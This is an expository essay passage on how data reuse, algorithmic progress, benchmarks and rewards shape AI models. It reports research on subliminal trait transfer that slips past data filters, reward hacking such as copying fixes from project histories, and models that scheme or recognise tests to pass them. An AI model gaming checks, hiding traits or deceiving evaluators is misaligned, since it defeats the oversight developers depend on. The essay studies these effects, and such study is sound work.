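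When models learn from the output of earlier models, rare cases disappear first. Suppose one sentence in 10,000 concerns a particular rare disease, and each model writes 10,000 sentences to train its successor. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37 per cent. If none does, a successor that learns only from these frequencies will never mention it again. If the disease survives, it may appear once or three times, and the next model starts from that new frequency. The chance that it has disappeared after five generations is about 73 per cent, while a topic that makes up a hundredth of the corpus is almost certainly still there.

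Population geneticists call the same process genetic drift, and it requires no selection. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) likewise treats recursive training as a random walk, and finds that biased estimates speed up the collapse. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) defines the extreme case as total collapse, in which the model only ever produces one token.

But Shumailov's main experiment discarded the old corpus in every round, which developers have no reason to do. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) compares replacing the data with accumulating it. For a simple linear model, the error can be calculated exactly. With replacement, every generation adds the same amount of error, so the error after ten generations is ten times what it was after the first. With accumulation, each new batch is a smaller share of the data, and generation *i* adds only 1/i²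 as much error as the first. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65, so the total error levels off.

Web crawls mostly accumulate, so the case where new data is added to old is the better guide to practice. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* points out that a model trained on the growing mix can still be worse than one trained on real data alone, and recent work has turned to how much real data to add in each round and how to weight it. DeepSeek's engineers instead filter out the output of weaker models and poor machine translations, which *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) calls "implicit duplication" because such text adds little to what the corpus already contains. Synthetic text that has passed a check can add more. When a test keeps only working programs, for example, the next model trains on code that its teacher could not reliably produce.

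### Subliminal learning

Filters remove only what they can detect. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that a model can pass on a trait to another model through text that contains no visible sign of it. They called this *subliminal learning*.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which experimenters give a teacher model the system prompt "You love owls" and ask it to continue a list of numbers such as 192, 437, 362. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format, then fine-tune a student model on the rest. The student starts from the same base model as the teacher but never receives the owl prompt. When asked for its favourite animal, it often names the owl.

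Feng and colleagues repeated this with cats and 25,800 lists of numbers. They trained the student with a rank-1 adapter, which leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a very simple correction to each weight matrix, and the student named the cat 87 per cent of the time. When they let all the weights change instead, it named the cat 3 per cent of the time.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. The prompt about cats shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, which slightly changes the probabilities of numbers in ways specific to that model. Training the student to predict the numbers pushes its activity in the same direction. If the student is a copy of the same model, that direction also represents cats. When Blank and colleagues cancelled the shift in the teacher but kept the prompt,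 the effect almost disappeared.

On this account, a different model should learn nothing about cats from the numbers, and early results seemed to support this. Cloud and colleagues could not pass the owl preference from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) recounts that shuffling the numbers also destroyed the signal. Tang and colleagues have since shown that a shared starting point is not strictly necessary. They used small open models, mostly from the Pythia family, whose initial weights and training data order they could vary separately. They counted the runs in which a student gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student did.

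| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer between unrelated models therefore occurs but is weak, at least through lists of numbers. In Pythia, the strongest cases often came after training so long that it had also worsened the student's general language ability.

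Researchers also dispute how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to adapters of a certain size (LoRA is the usual kind of adapter) and show that it depends heavily on context. One of their student models named the wolf in 98 per cent of answers under the system prompt used in its training, but in only 13 per cent with no system prompt, compared with 9 per cent before training. Feng and colleagues found that the apparent advantage of a certain adapter size disappears when the experimenter tunes the learning rate for each adapter, and that training all the weights can also transfer the trait, given far more data. The dependence on context still stands, and it makes accidental transfer harder to predict and detect.

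Models can also pass on traits less trivial than a favourite animal. In *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), a teacher learned to reply in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on the teacher's numbers did so for 23.5 per cent of such prompts and never for men's names. Students trained on numbers from a teacher steered to cheat at chess tried to cheat in 58 per cent of games, compared with 11 per cent for the original model. Traits can also pass between models through reinforcement learning. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), students trained only on their own outputs, which a judge model with a hidden trait had scored. The students acquired the trait in 17 of 48 versions of the experiment.

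Visible habits can spread to any model that trains on text that shows them, while hidden habits spread mainly among closely related models. Models are probably most exposed to inherited habits within a single laboratory or a family of open models, where one fine-tuned version often writes or grades the training data for another version of the same base.

### Slowing progress or steering it

Up to 2026, a lack of data seems to have slowed AI less than a lack of chips. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes the pause in the growth of pretraining to a chip shortage and to the discovery of more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. Most of the training sets that developers have described are about a tenth the size of the estimated effective stock of data. This comparison makes data look somewhat more plentiful than it is, because the estimate counts repeated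 passes over the same data and would shrink under a stricter filter.

A shortage of text could slow progress later in the decade. If training text is fixed at 300 trillion tokens, the Chinchilla formula gives a loss of at least 1.73 no matter how many weights a model has. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that larger models could still gain the equivalent of about a hundredfold increase in compute before levelling off, and they expect new methods to get around the limit. Bengio and colleagues report that experts disagree about how much data scarcity will matter and that the supply after 2030 is unclear.

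The scarcity of human text already favours progress in subjects where a machine can check the answer. A laboratory with enough chips can produce another trillion tokens of tested programs, but it has no comparable way to produce another trillion tokens of sound legal judgement or of conversation in a language with few speakers. The scarcity also gives the few models that serve as teachers a large influence over how other models behave.

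## Better algorithms and why some ideas survive

A laboratory that cannot get more chips or text can still train a better model by finding better ways to use them. *Algorithmic efficiency* describes how little compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance. In 2012, the image-recognition network AlexNet beat all its rivals. Hernandez and Brown calculated in 2020 that by 2019 developers could match it with 44 times less training compute, so the compute needed had halved about every 15 months.

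### Measuring the gain

The simplest way to estimate the trend for language models is to pick a test score, find the models that reach it, and see how their training compute falls over time. Developers often keep their training compute secret, so the estimate may rest on only a few models. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the compute. A trend line through those two models would imply a gain of 5^12 a year, or about 240 million-fold, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes is absurd.

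Researchers therefore fit statistical models to many systems at once. In 2024, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues did this with hundreds of language models and concluded that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, an almost threefold gain in efficiency each year. This was the standard figure for some time.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at a higher one. They combined scores from 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of ability, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They then assumed that

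ability = k ln F + b,

where F is training compute, k is how much ability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. To find k they used three families of Llama models, because each family contains models of several sizes trained in the same way. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Getting the same rise from compute alone would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about six times as much, so their central estimate is a sixfold gain in efficiency each year. For the models with the highest b at any time, rather than the most capable ones, it is about ninefold.

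The method's weak point is k. Using the Llama 2 family alone gives a fourfold gain, using Llama 3.1 gives a twentyfold gain, and the full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold. The method also assumes that k stays the same as algorithms improve, meaning that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in small and large models.

### Improvements that grow with scale

That assumption is probably wrong. The 2024 estimate implied a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the inventions responsible. They began with *ablations*, experiments in which a researcher swaps one part of a working model for an older equivalent and measures how much more compute the model then needs. In a transformer with 3.6 million weights, a newer optimiser (the procedure that turns errors into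 changes to the weights) reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.67, a newer way of encoding word order by 1.44, and a newer activation function by 1.17.

Gundlach and colleagues used the LSTM, the leading kind of recurrent network before the transformer, as their starting point for the whole period. By multiplying the separate savings, they predicted that a modern transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, but in these small models it was only 7.9 times as efficient. They suspect that an old part does worse in a modern model than it did among the parts it was designed for, which would make ablations exaggerate what each invention contributed. Even with published estimates for better data, tokenisers and mixture-of-experts designs included, the total gain in efficiency was less than 100-fold.

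They then trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. A modern transformer and one built with 2017 components improved with compute at almost the same rate. The later changes therefore saved roughly the same proportion of compute at every size, while the transformer's advantage over the LSTM kept growing.

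Such an advantage builds up quickly. In the fitted curves, the part of the loss that training can remove falls as C^(−0.067) for the LSTM and as C^(−0.093) for the transformer, where C is training compute. Halving it takes about 31,000 times as much compute with an LSTM (2^(1/0.067)) and about 1,700 times as much with a transformer (2^(1/0.093)). If the two designs start with the same removable loss at the same compute, the transformer is 18 times as efficient after one halving and about 325 times as efficient after two.

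Suppose a laboratory switches to the transformer, makes no further changes to its algorithms, and uses four times as much compute every year. Its models' efficiency will improve by about 70 per cent a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with its own first transformer. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that real transformers gained 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs, but nothing relative to a fixed transformer design.

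At the scale of 2023, which they take as 1.3 × 10^22 operations, they estimate that switching from LSTMs to transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of 352. The Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between model size and text cut it by another factor of 3.7, and this saving also grows with scale. Everything else they counted contributed a factor of about 2.6, which brings the total to roughly 3,360. Because the factors multiply, their shares have to be compared in logarithms. On that measure, the first two changes account for ln(352 × 3.7)/ln(3,360), or 88 per cent, of the gain.

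The direction of this result is more certain than its size. The experiments show the gap between LSTMs and transformers widening, but the largest used less than a ten-thousandth of the compute to which the estimate applies. If the difference between the two exponents were 25 per cent smaller or larger, the total gain would be 485-fold or 35,860-fold, respectively. Researchers have also spent years learning to scale transformers and very little time on scaling LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might do better than those tested. However, Gundlach and colleagues may understate the saving from mixture-of-experts, which they treat as fixed at twofold. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies that put it at 7-fold and 20-fold in large models and found that it grows with compute.

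Genewein and colleagues think efficiency gains have come mostly from many small improvements, not from a few breakthroughs like the transformer. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues count against this view for changes to the model itself up to 2023, but they did not test training data, where many small improvements could well have added up.

### How much comes from data

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published model recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on the combinations, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy sets of questions. At 10^19 operations, the newest text gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency over the oldest, and the newest recipe gave a 3.7-fold gain. Together they gave about 15-fold, well below the 44-fold gain they would have given if their effects multiplied.

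Careful filtering may matter less at the frontier, however. A small model has little capacity to spare for bad text, but a large model trained on a heavily filtered collection soon runs out of text and has to repeat it. Forethought cites work in which filtering helped at low compute but hurt at high compute. Patel and Han add that much research on model design has made large training runs possible by preventing numerical failures or memory shortages, a benefit their small runs would not show.

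| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Halving time | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | about 3× | 8 months | Pretraining, 2012–2023 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 5 months | The most capable models on 38 tests |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× | 11 months | Model design and scaling, 2012–2023 |
| Patel and Han | 1.57× | 18 months | Model design and data at 10^19 operations, 2019–2025 |

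Patel and Han's low figure is for a small, fixed amount of compute, while the others track models that were growing. Some of the difference is therefore to be expected if some improvements help more at larger scale. The Epoch AI essay gives a personal best guess of tenfold a year, including training after pretraining, with an 80 per cent interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

### Effective compute

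*Effective compute* is physical training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some starting date. Genewein and colleagues multiply 3.75-fold annual growth from cheaper computing and higher spending by a threefold annual gain in efficiency, then round the result from 11.25 down to 10. On this estimate, matching next year's largest training run with this year's algorithms would take ten times as much compute as this year's largest run. A decade of such growth would multiply effective compute by ten billion.

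Most of the uncertainty comes from the efficiency factor. The product is 22.5 using the sixfold estimate from Ho and colleagues, but it runs from 7.5 to almost 190 using the range in the Epoch AI essay.

Multiplying the factors also hides the fact that growth in one can depend on growth in another. The laboratory that switched to transformers and had no further ideas, for example, would record no more efficiency gains once it stopped adding compute. This dependence matters for whether AI research could speed itself up without more chips.

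Some gains can also be counted twice. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, imagines a company whose chips run at 60 per cent of their theoretical speed. It buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and the rate drops to 40 per cent until its engineers restore it to 60. If the company records this as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain and multiplies it by the growth in its chips, it has counted the same improvement twice. Distillation also distorts estimates, because published figures usually leave out the compute used to train the teacher model. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's abilities with about 3 per cent of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the teacher.

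Byrnes gives the small example of GPT-2, which cost OpenAI about $43,000 to train in 2019. A program called nanochat can now train a model that matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73. Byrnes roughly divides this 600-fold saving over seven years into 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from code that makes fuller use of the chips, and 8-fold from better data. Together, the last three give a 100-fold saving, or slightly less than twofold a year, which again is slower than the estimates for frontier models.

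Effective compute leaves out improvements that do not reduce the compute needed for training. With a million tokens of text in its context, *DeepSeek-V4*'s larger model needs 27 per cent as many operations per token as its predecessor, V3.2, and 10 per cent as much memory for its record of the conversation. This is a large gain for a company short of memory chips, but it does not show up in a measure of training efficiency. A single multiplier also poorly describes what a model gains from learning to reason at length or to use tools.

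### How an idea reaches the main run

Laboratories test far more ideas than they use. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes how the company's engineers chose the design of SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights. They began with an architecture that already worked, as most developers do. Alibaba's first Qwen models, for example, started from Llama, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 started from DeepSeek-V3. The SmolLM3 engineers changed one thing at a time, kept each change only if a trial showed a benefit without serious harm elsewhere, and used the improved version as the baseline for the next trial. According to Hugging Face's *SmolLM3*, each trial of a design change used the full-sized model but only 100 billion tokens of text, less than 1 per cent of the 11 trillion used in the main run.

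Many ideas that pass a small trial later disappoint. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared ten optimisers with AdamW, the usual choice. Several had come with claims of a twofold speedup, but tuning a single setting of a commonly used AdamW baseline could double its speed too. Many of the claims therefore reflected a poorly tuned baseline. Against a well-tuned AdamW, the best alternatives were 1.4 times as fast in models with 0.1 billion weights and only 1.1 times as fast in models with 1.2 billion. The ranking could also change late in a training run, so stopping a trial early is risky. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Semenov and colleagues, 2025) found that one group of optimisers beat AdamW in small models with large batches of data but lost the advantage in larger models.

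A larger trial can catch these mistakes, but it cannot help an idea that was dropped after a small one. A design might need 25 per cent more compute than the current one in a small trial, but gain on it with scale as fast as the transformer gained on the LSTM. In a run 100,000 times as large, it would be about 70 times as efficient as the current design. A laboratory that tested it only at the small size would drop it. Testing at several sizes would show that it improves faster with scale, but this takes more compute and still misses any benefit that appears only above the largest size tested. Reinforcement learning for reasoning may be an example. According to the Epoch AI essay, it would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model as weak as GPT-2.

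Existing code adds another selection pressure. Hugging Face's first requirement for its training software was that it support the chosen architecture or be easy to extend. An idea that changes one line can go into the next trial, but one that needs new low-level code for thousands of chips must seem promising enough to justify months of engineering. DeepSeek-V4 reused, unchanged, V3's method of predicting several tokens at once because it had already worked. Its engineers removed V3's limit on how many machines each token could use, but doing so required them to redesign how they spread the work across chips.

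Sometimes an idea survives because somebody repairs it. In an ordinary transformer, each layer adds its output to a signal that runs through the whole network. *Hyper-connections* split this signal into several streams and let the model learn how to mix them. They improved performance, but DeepSeek found that training often became unstable in models with many layers. If each mixing step enlarged the signal by 10 per cent, 60 layers would enlarge it about 300-fold. DeepSeek's version prevents mixing from enlarging the signal by requiring that no mixing weight is negative and that each row and column of weights adds up to one. DeepSeek wrote new code to limit the extra memory and computation, then used this version in a model with 1.6 trillion weights.

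DeepSeek-V4 also adopted Muon, an optimiser that adjusts each matrix of weights as a whole instead of treating every weight separately. Muon was among the alternatives whose advantage shrank in the tests by Wen and colleagues, but DeepSeek reports that it made training faster and more stable, and even a 10 per cent saving is worthwhile in a very expensive run. Three months later, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* used a modified Muon that treats parts of some matrices independently. The makers of GLM 5 and Kimi-K3 also found this modification useful. An optimiser can thus spread and diversify among rival companies whose models share no weights.

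In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) traced 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 to the papers that introduced them. About half of those papers used no more compute than training GPT-2 took, and the experiments behind the original transformer ran on one machine with eight chips. Good ideas may often take little compute to discover, or laboratories may seldom pursue ideas that look good only in trials that need a lot of it. A list of successes can't show which explanation is right, because it leaves out everything that laboratories tried and dropped.

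The filter may become less biased as compute grows. The compute used for innovations that needed substantial experiments rose about 2.5-fold a year. Forethought argues that larger experiments make scale-dependent ideas hard to miss, since even a badly built transformer would easily beat an LSTM at today's scale. But compute for the largest training runs has grown faster, at about fourfold a year, so the gap between experiments and the largest runs has probably widened.

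## Tests and rewards that decide which behaviour is kept

Laboratories use automatic scores to choose between behaviours as well as algorithms, during reinforcement learning and when deciding which version of a model to release. Both kinds of selection work best when a computer can judge the result.

### Checkable rewards

A proof checker accepts a mathematical proof, written in a formal language, only if every step follows from the earlier ones. A test suite runs a program and compares its output with the right answer. These checks take so little computation that a developer can run millions of them, and persuasive wording doesn't help a wrong answer pass. To score a legal opinion, the developer needs either human graders, who are slow and expensive, or a reward model, which can give a high score to a bad but persuasive answer. This difference is a large part of why AI has advanced fastest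 in mathematics and programming.

In one common method, the model makes several attempts at each problem, and training compares each attempt's score with the group's average. Suppose a pass scores 1, a failure scores 0, and 4 of 16 attempts pass. The average is 0.25, so each pass is 0.75 above it and each failure 0.25 below. Training makes the words of the passing attempts more probable and those of the failures less probable, in proportion to these differences. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every score equals the average, so the method works only on problems that the model solves sometimes but not always. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries will fail all 16 attempts 85 per cent of the time.

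Reinforcement learning can substantially improve even a model that has already had plenty of it. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) describes how the company, which sells the coding agent Devin, trained the Chinese model Kimi K3 further on programming. The model's score rose from 44.2 to 50.0 per cent on FrontierCode 1.1, Cognition's own coding test, and from 68.5 to 73.0 per cent on another test, DeepSWE 1.1.

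A checker rewards any attempt that passes. For example, a model might solve a programming task properly in 4 per cent of its attempts, and in another 1 per cent recognise the test inputs and print the expected answers. If the developer trains the model to imitate the passing attempts, a fifth of the examples will be shortcuts. The trained model may then pass almost every time and still take the shortcut in one attempt out of five. But if no attempt uses the shortcut, training cannot strengthen it. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* suggests that many current models finish training without some kinds of cheating for this reason.

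### Goodhart's law

A test score is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for a quality that the developer cannot measure directly. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. This can happen without any dishonesty, for example when developers select on a noisy score.

Suppose a laboratory tests several candidate models and keeps the one with the highest score. The candidates' true quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the test adds a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points. The variance of the scores is 1² + 3² = 10. Quality accounts for a tenth of this variance, so on average only a tenth of the winner's lead over the typical candidate reflects higher quality.

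Suppose the test also has a flaw. By chance, one candidate in 1,000 uses a trick that adds 20 points to its score and is unrelated to its quality.

| Candidates | Winner's lead in score | Real lead | Lead in score with the flaw | Real lead with the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.9 | 0.49 | 5.0 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 7.9 | 0.79 | 9.1 | 0.72 |
| 1,000 | 10.3 | 1.03 | 17.0 | 0.43 |

Without the flaw, a wider search still finds better models, although the score overstates the winner's quality by more as the search widens. With the flaw, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of 1,000 candidates uses the trick, and a candidate that uses it almost always wins. Searching through 1,000 candidates then gives a slightly worse model, on average, than searching through ten. A second test with different errors and flaws would reveal most of the winner's false lead, provided the laboratory did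 not also use that test to choose the winner.

### Private entries on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site converts the votes into a rating for each model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that it let some companies test several variants privately and publish only the best result. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release and 10 from Google between January and March 2025, but found none from academic laboratories.

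To see how much luck alone could affect a rating, they entered two identical copies of one small model. The copies were rated 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 21 points. If that margin marks a 95 per cent interval, the standard error is nearly 11 points, and the highest-rated of 27 identical copies would on average be rated about 21 points too high.

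Private testing also finds variants that voters truly prefer, because real variants differ. When Singh and colleagues entered two versions of a larger model, they were rated 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models between them. The simulations are weaker evidence than these live trials because the paper gives inconsistent figures for the gain, about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

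Companies with more entries also collect more of the users' questions, which they can train on. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned models on mixtures containing different amounts of Arena data. Increasing the share from zero to 70 per cent raised the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from similar questions, from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, but improved its performance on other tasks only a little. A developer who chose between these models by their ArenaHard scores would mostly be selecting for the amount of Arena data used in training.

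### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

Coding tests avoid the variability of votes, but they can have flaws like the one in the numerical example. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published in August 2024, became the standard test of coding agents. It has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. In each task, the model reads a description of a problem and changes the project's code, and hidden tests then check the result.

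In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently. Engineers found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them. Some tests required a function to have a particular name that the task never mentioned. Others checked for fixes to three bugs when the task described only one.

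That makes about 82 faulty tasks, or 16 per cent of the benchmark. A model that solved every other task and none of these would score about 84 per cent, and the best published score was already 80.9 per cent. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one case, its written reasoning included a parameter from the software's release notes that the hidden tests required. OpenAI then used another model to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and all three reproduced the original fix or details of the task description for some tasks. Near the top of the scale, higher scores had come to depend partly on what a model had memorised.

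Test results overstate how useful AI-written code is, even when the AI passes the tests without cheating. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests, after allowing for inconsistency in the maintainers' own decisions. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 changes, according to a summary on daily.dev, a news site for programmers. They rejected some for poor style and others because the code broke something else or failed at its main job. METR notes that the agents, unlike human contributors, could not revise their work after feedback, so the result does not establish a fixed limit on their ability.

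OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation after finding about 30 per cent of its tasks broken. A separate audit of the whole set, described in *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24 per cent. Both benchmarks take their tests from real projects, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that programmers write such tests to confirm one particular change, not to recognise every valid solution.

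SWE-bench Pro also provided a recent case of *reward hacking*, in which a model scores highly in a way that defeats the task's purpose. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark because some models had copied solutions from the projects' change histories. If a developer trained a model on such tasks, reinforcement learning would strengthen the habit of looking up answers. To prevent such copying on SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI cuts off network access and deletes the part of each project's history that contains the human fix.

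### Grading code more strictly

Newer tests are designed to measure more of what programmers want. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks that maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote for Cognition, spending more than 40 hours on each. A solution scores zero if it breaks any rule that the maintainer considers grounds for rejection. One rule is that the model's own tests must fail on the original, broken code, because a test that passes there has not detected the problem. The task writers also tried to cheat their own grading with deliberately bad solutions, then wrote unusual but valid ones to see whether the grading wrongly rejected them.

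In one task, models had to send every warning in a program through a new logging function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The output was the same as if every line had gone through the function, so an ordinary test would have passed the code. FrontierCode rejected it because a later change to the logging function would affect only the warning's first line.

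Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) followed in October, less than five months after the first version. It has larger tasks and more rules about thoroughness. For example, if the instructions point out a bug in one part of the code, the model should also fix the same bug in a neighbouring part. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 45.5 per cent. Cognition observes that models have become very good at following long, precise specifications, which most coding tests require. One would expect this if developers had been selecting for success on those tests.

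The models also ranked differently on the new version of the test. Cognition's own SWE-2 was third of the eight models compared on version 1.1, with 50.0 per cent, and sixth on version 2.0, with 23.9 per cent. Its training may have suited the older test particularly well, or it may handle larger tasks less well. It still beat Kimi K3, the model it came from, by about six points on both versions, so its improvement over that model carried over to the new test.

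FrontierCode remains a proxy, and a language model judges whether some of its criteria are met. Cognition keeps the tasks private so that they do not leak into training data. This also makes it hard for outsiders to check the grading, and Cognition sells a product that competes with some of the companies whose models it grades.

### Motives behind the rewarded behaviour

Even a perfect check of a model's behaviour would not show why the model behaves that way. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* examines which motives would lead a model to do what reward strengthens. A motive here is a computation that favours actions expected to bring about a certain result, and the term implies nothing about feelings. The essay describes three kinds of motive that can lead a model to earn the highest possible reward.

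| Motive | Why it earns high reward | Likely behaviour after release |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking reward, or something closely tied to it | Reward is the goal | Keeps doing what training would reward |
| Scheming for a long-term goal | High reward gets the model released with its goal intact | Seeks lasting power to pursue the goal |
| A patchwork of narrow aims, such as passing the visible tests and pleasing the grader | Each aim pays off in one part of training | Depends on the aims, and may differ little from behaviour in training |

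As long as these motives lead to the same actions, training cannot tell them apart. In terms of Price's equation, the covariance between motive and fitness is zero. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* argues that after release, a capable reward-seeker would find new and creative ways to get reward as they became available, while an AI with a patchwork of motives fitted to the training tasks would be unlikely to do so.

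The table omits following instructions, the motive developers usually intend, because it earns less whenever the reward is flawed. If tasks like the faulty ones in SWE-bench Verified were used for training, a model that fixed exactly the bug described would often get no reward, while one that guessed what the hidden tests checked for would get full reward. Developers can fix the tests. They can also use *inoculation prompting*, which means changing the instructions during training to ask for whatever the tests reward, so that a model earns reward by following them.

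When reward alone does not determine which motives a model ends up with, other influences do. A model starts with habits from pretraining, and reinforcement learning may end before it has replaced them. One general goal may take fewer weights to represent than many separate habits, which would favour reward-seeking and scheming. Scheming is also favoured because almost any long-term goal can motivate it. But a schemer has to work out why reward serves its goal, and training that favours quick answers would favour a motive that doesn't require this step. The essay gives no estimate of how much each consideration matters, so together they do not provide a forecast.

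Developers' own tests also select among motives. In an "honest test", the developer credibly offers high reward for harmful or useless behaviour. A pure reward-seeker accepts and so reveals itself, but a schemer that wants to be released may decline. The test can therefore remove reward-seekers and leave competent schemers, unless the developer can find them another way. Developers who keep retraining a model until it passes may also teach it to recognise tests. According to the essay, this seems to have happened to some extent with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

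The argument works best for models whose motives come mainly from repeated training on similar tasks. Early accidents could matter more than it assumes. For example, a model punished for a crude trick early on may never try a subtler version that would have earned more reward. The follow-up essay also acknowledges that the account leaves out a model's own reflection, which might be the main source of its motives. It adds that models with lasting memories could pick up motives from one another after release.

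### A simulation of evolving values

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) applies the same problem to a population of models over many generations. Each simulated model is only a collection of "beliefs". Each belief has a true value, which is positive if the belief does good in the world, and an alignment signal, which is its contribution to the model's score on a test of good behaviour. A belief is deceptive if it does harm but raises the score. A model with test score F has a chance of being the parent of a model in the next generation that is proportional to e^(βF), where β is the strength of selection. At β = 15, a model that scores 0.1 higher than another is about 4.5 times as likely to be chosen.

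In the simplest version, both numbers follow bell curves with correlation ρ, and the expected share of deceptive beliefs at the start is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π.

The share of beliefs that score high on the test but are harmful is a quarter when the test is unrelated to true value (ρ = 0) and about 10 per cent when ρ = 0.8. At ρ = 0, the share rose to 35 per cent by the end of the simulation, because selection removed low-scoring beliefs and half of the high-scoring ones were harmful. At ρ = 1, no harmful beliefs remained. The final test scores were almost the same at ρ = 0 and ρ = 1, so an evaluator who saw only the scores could not have told the two populations apart.

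Eicher then divided the beliefs into benign, neutral and deceptive clusters, with the benign and deceptive ones scoring equally well on average. When the deceptive cluster supplied 10 per cent of the initial beliefs, deceptive beliefs made up 32 per cent of the final ones. The comparison overstates the rise somewhat, because the final figure also counts beliefs from the other clusters that happen to do harm and score well. Random mutations in beliefs between generations let selection push scores much higher. At β = 15 the average final score was 0.96 with mutations and 0.70 without, but true value did not rise with the score.

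Eicher also tried several remedies. Changing the test to target common deceptive beliefs lowered average true value by 0.060. Gradually raising the correlation between score and true value reduced the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points but also lowered test scores. Combining both remedies with mutation reduced the deceptive share by 8.7 points and raised true value by 0.122. In the conclusion, Eicher also lists test scores among the improvements, but the reported results show no significant change in them.

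These figures depend on the simulation's assumptions and cannot be used as estimates for real models. The beliefs act independently, and no simulated model plans to deceive its evaluator. Eicher did not test the remedies in pairs, so the results do not show whether the best outcome needed all three changes. In the most effective combination, the evaluator also gets better at recognising true value simply because the program raises the correlation. Real developers would have to achieve that improvement with tests that may themselves be flawed.

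## What buyers and users reward

A model that passes its developer's tests still has to satisfy the people who use it. *Deployment feedback* is the information and incentives from a system's use that shape its successors. Like test scores, most of this feedback is a proxy, because a developer can count ratings, repeat visits and sales but rarely sees whether an answer helped anyone.

### From use to the next version

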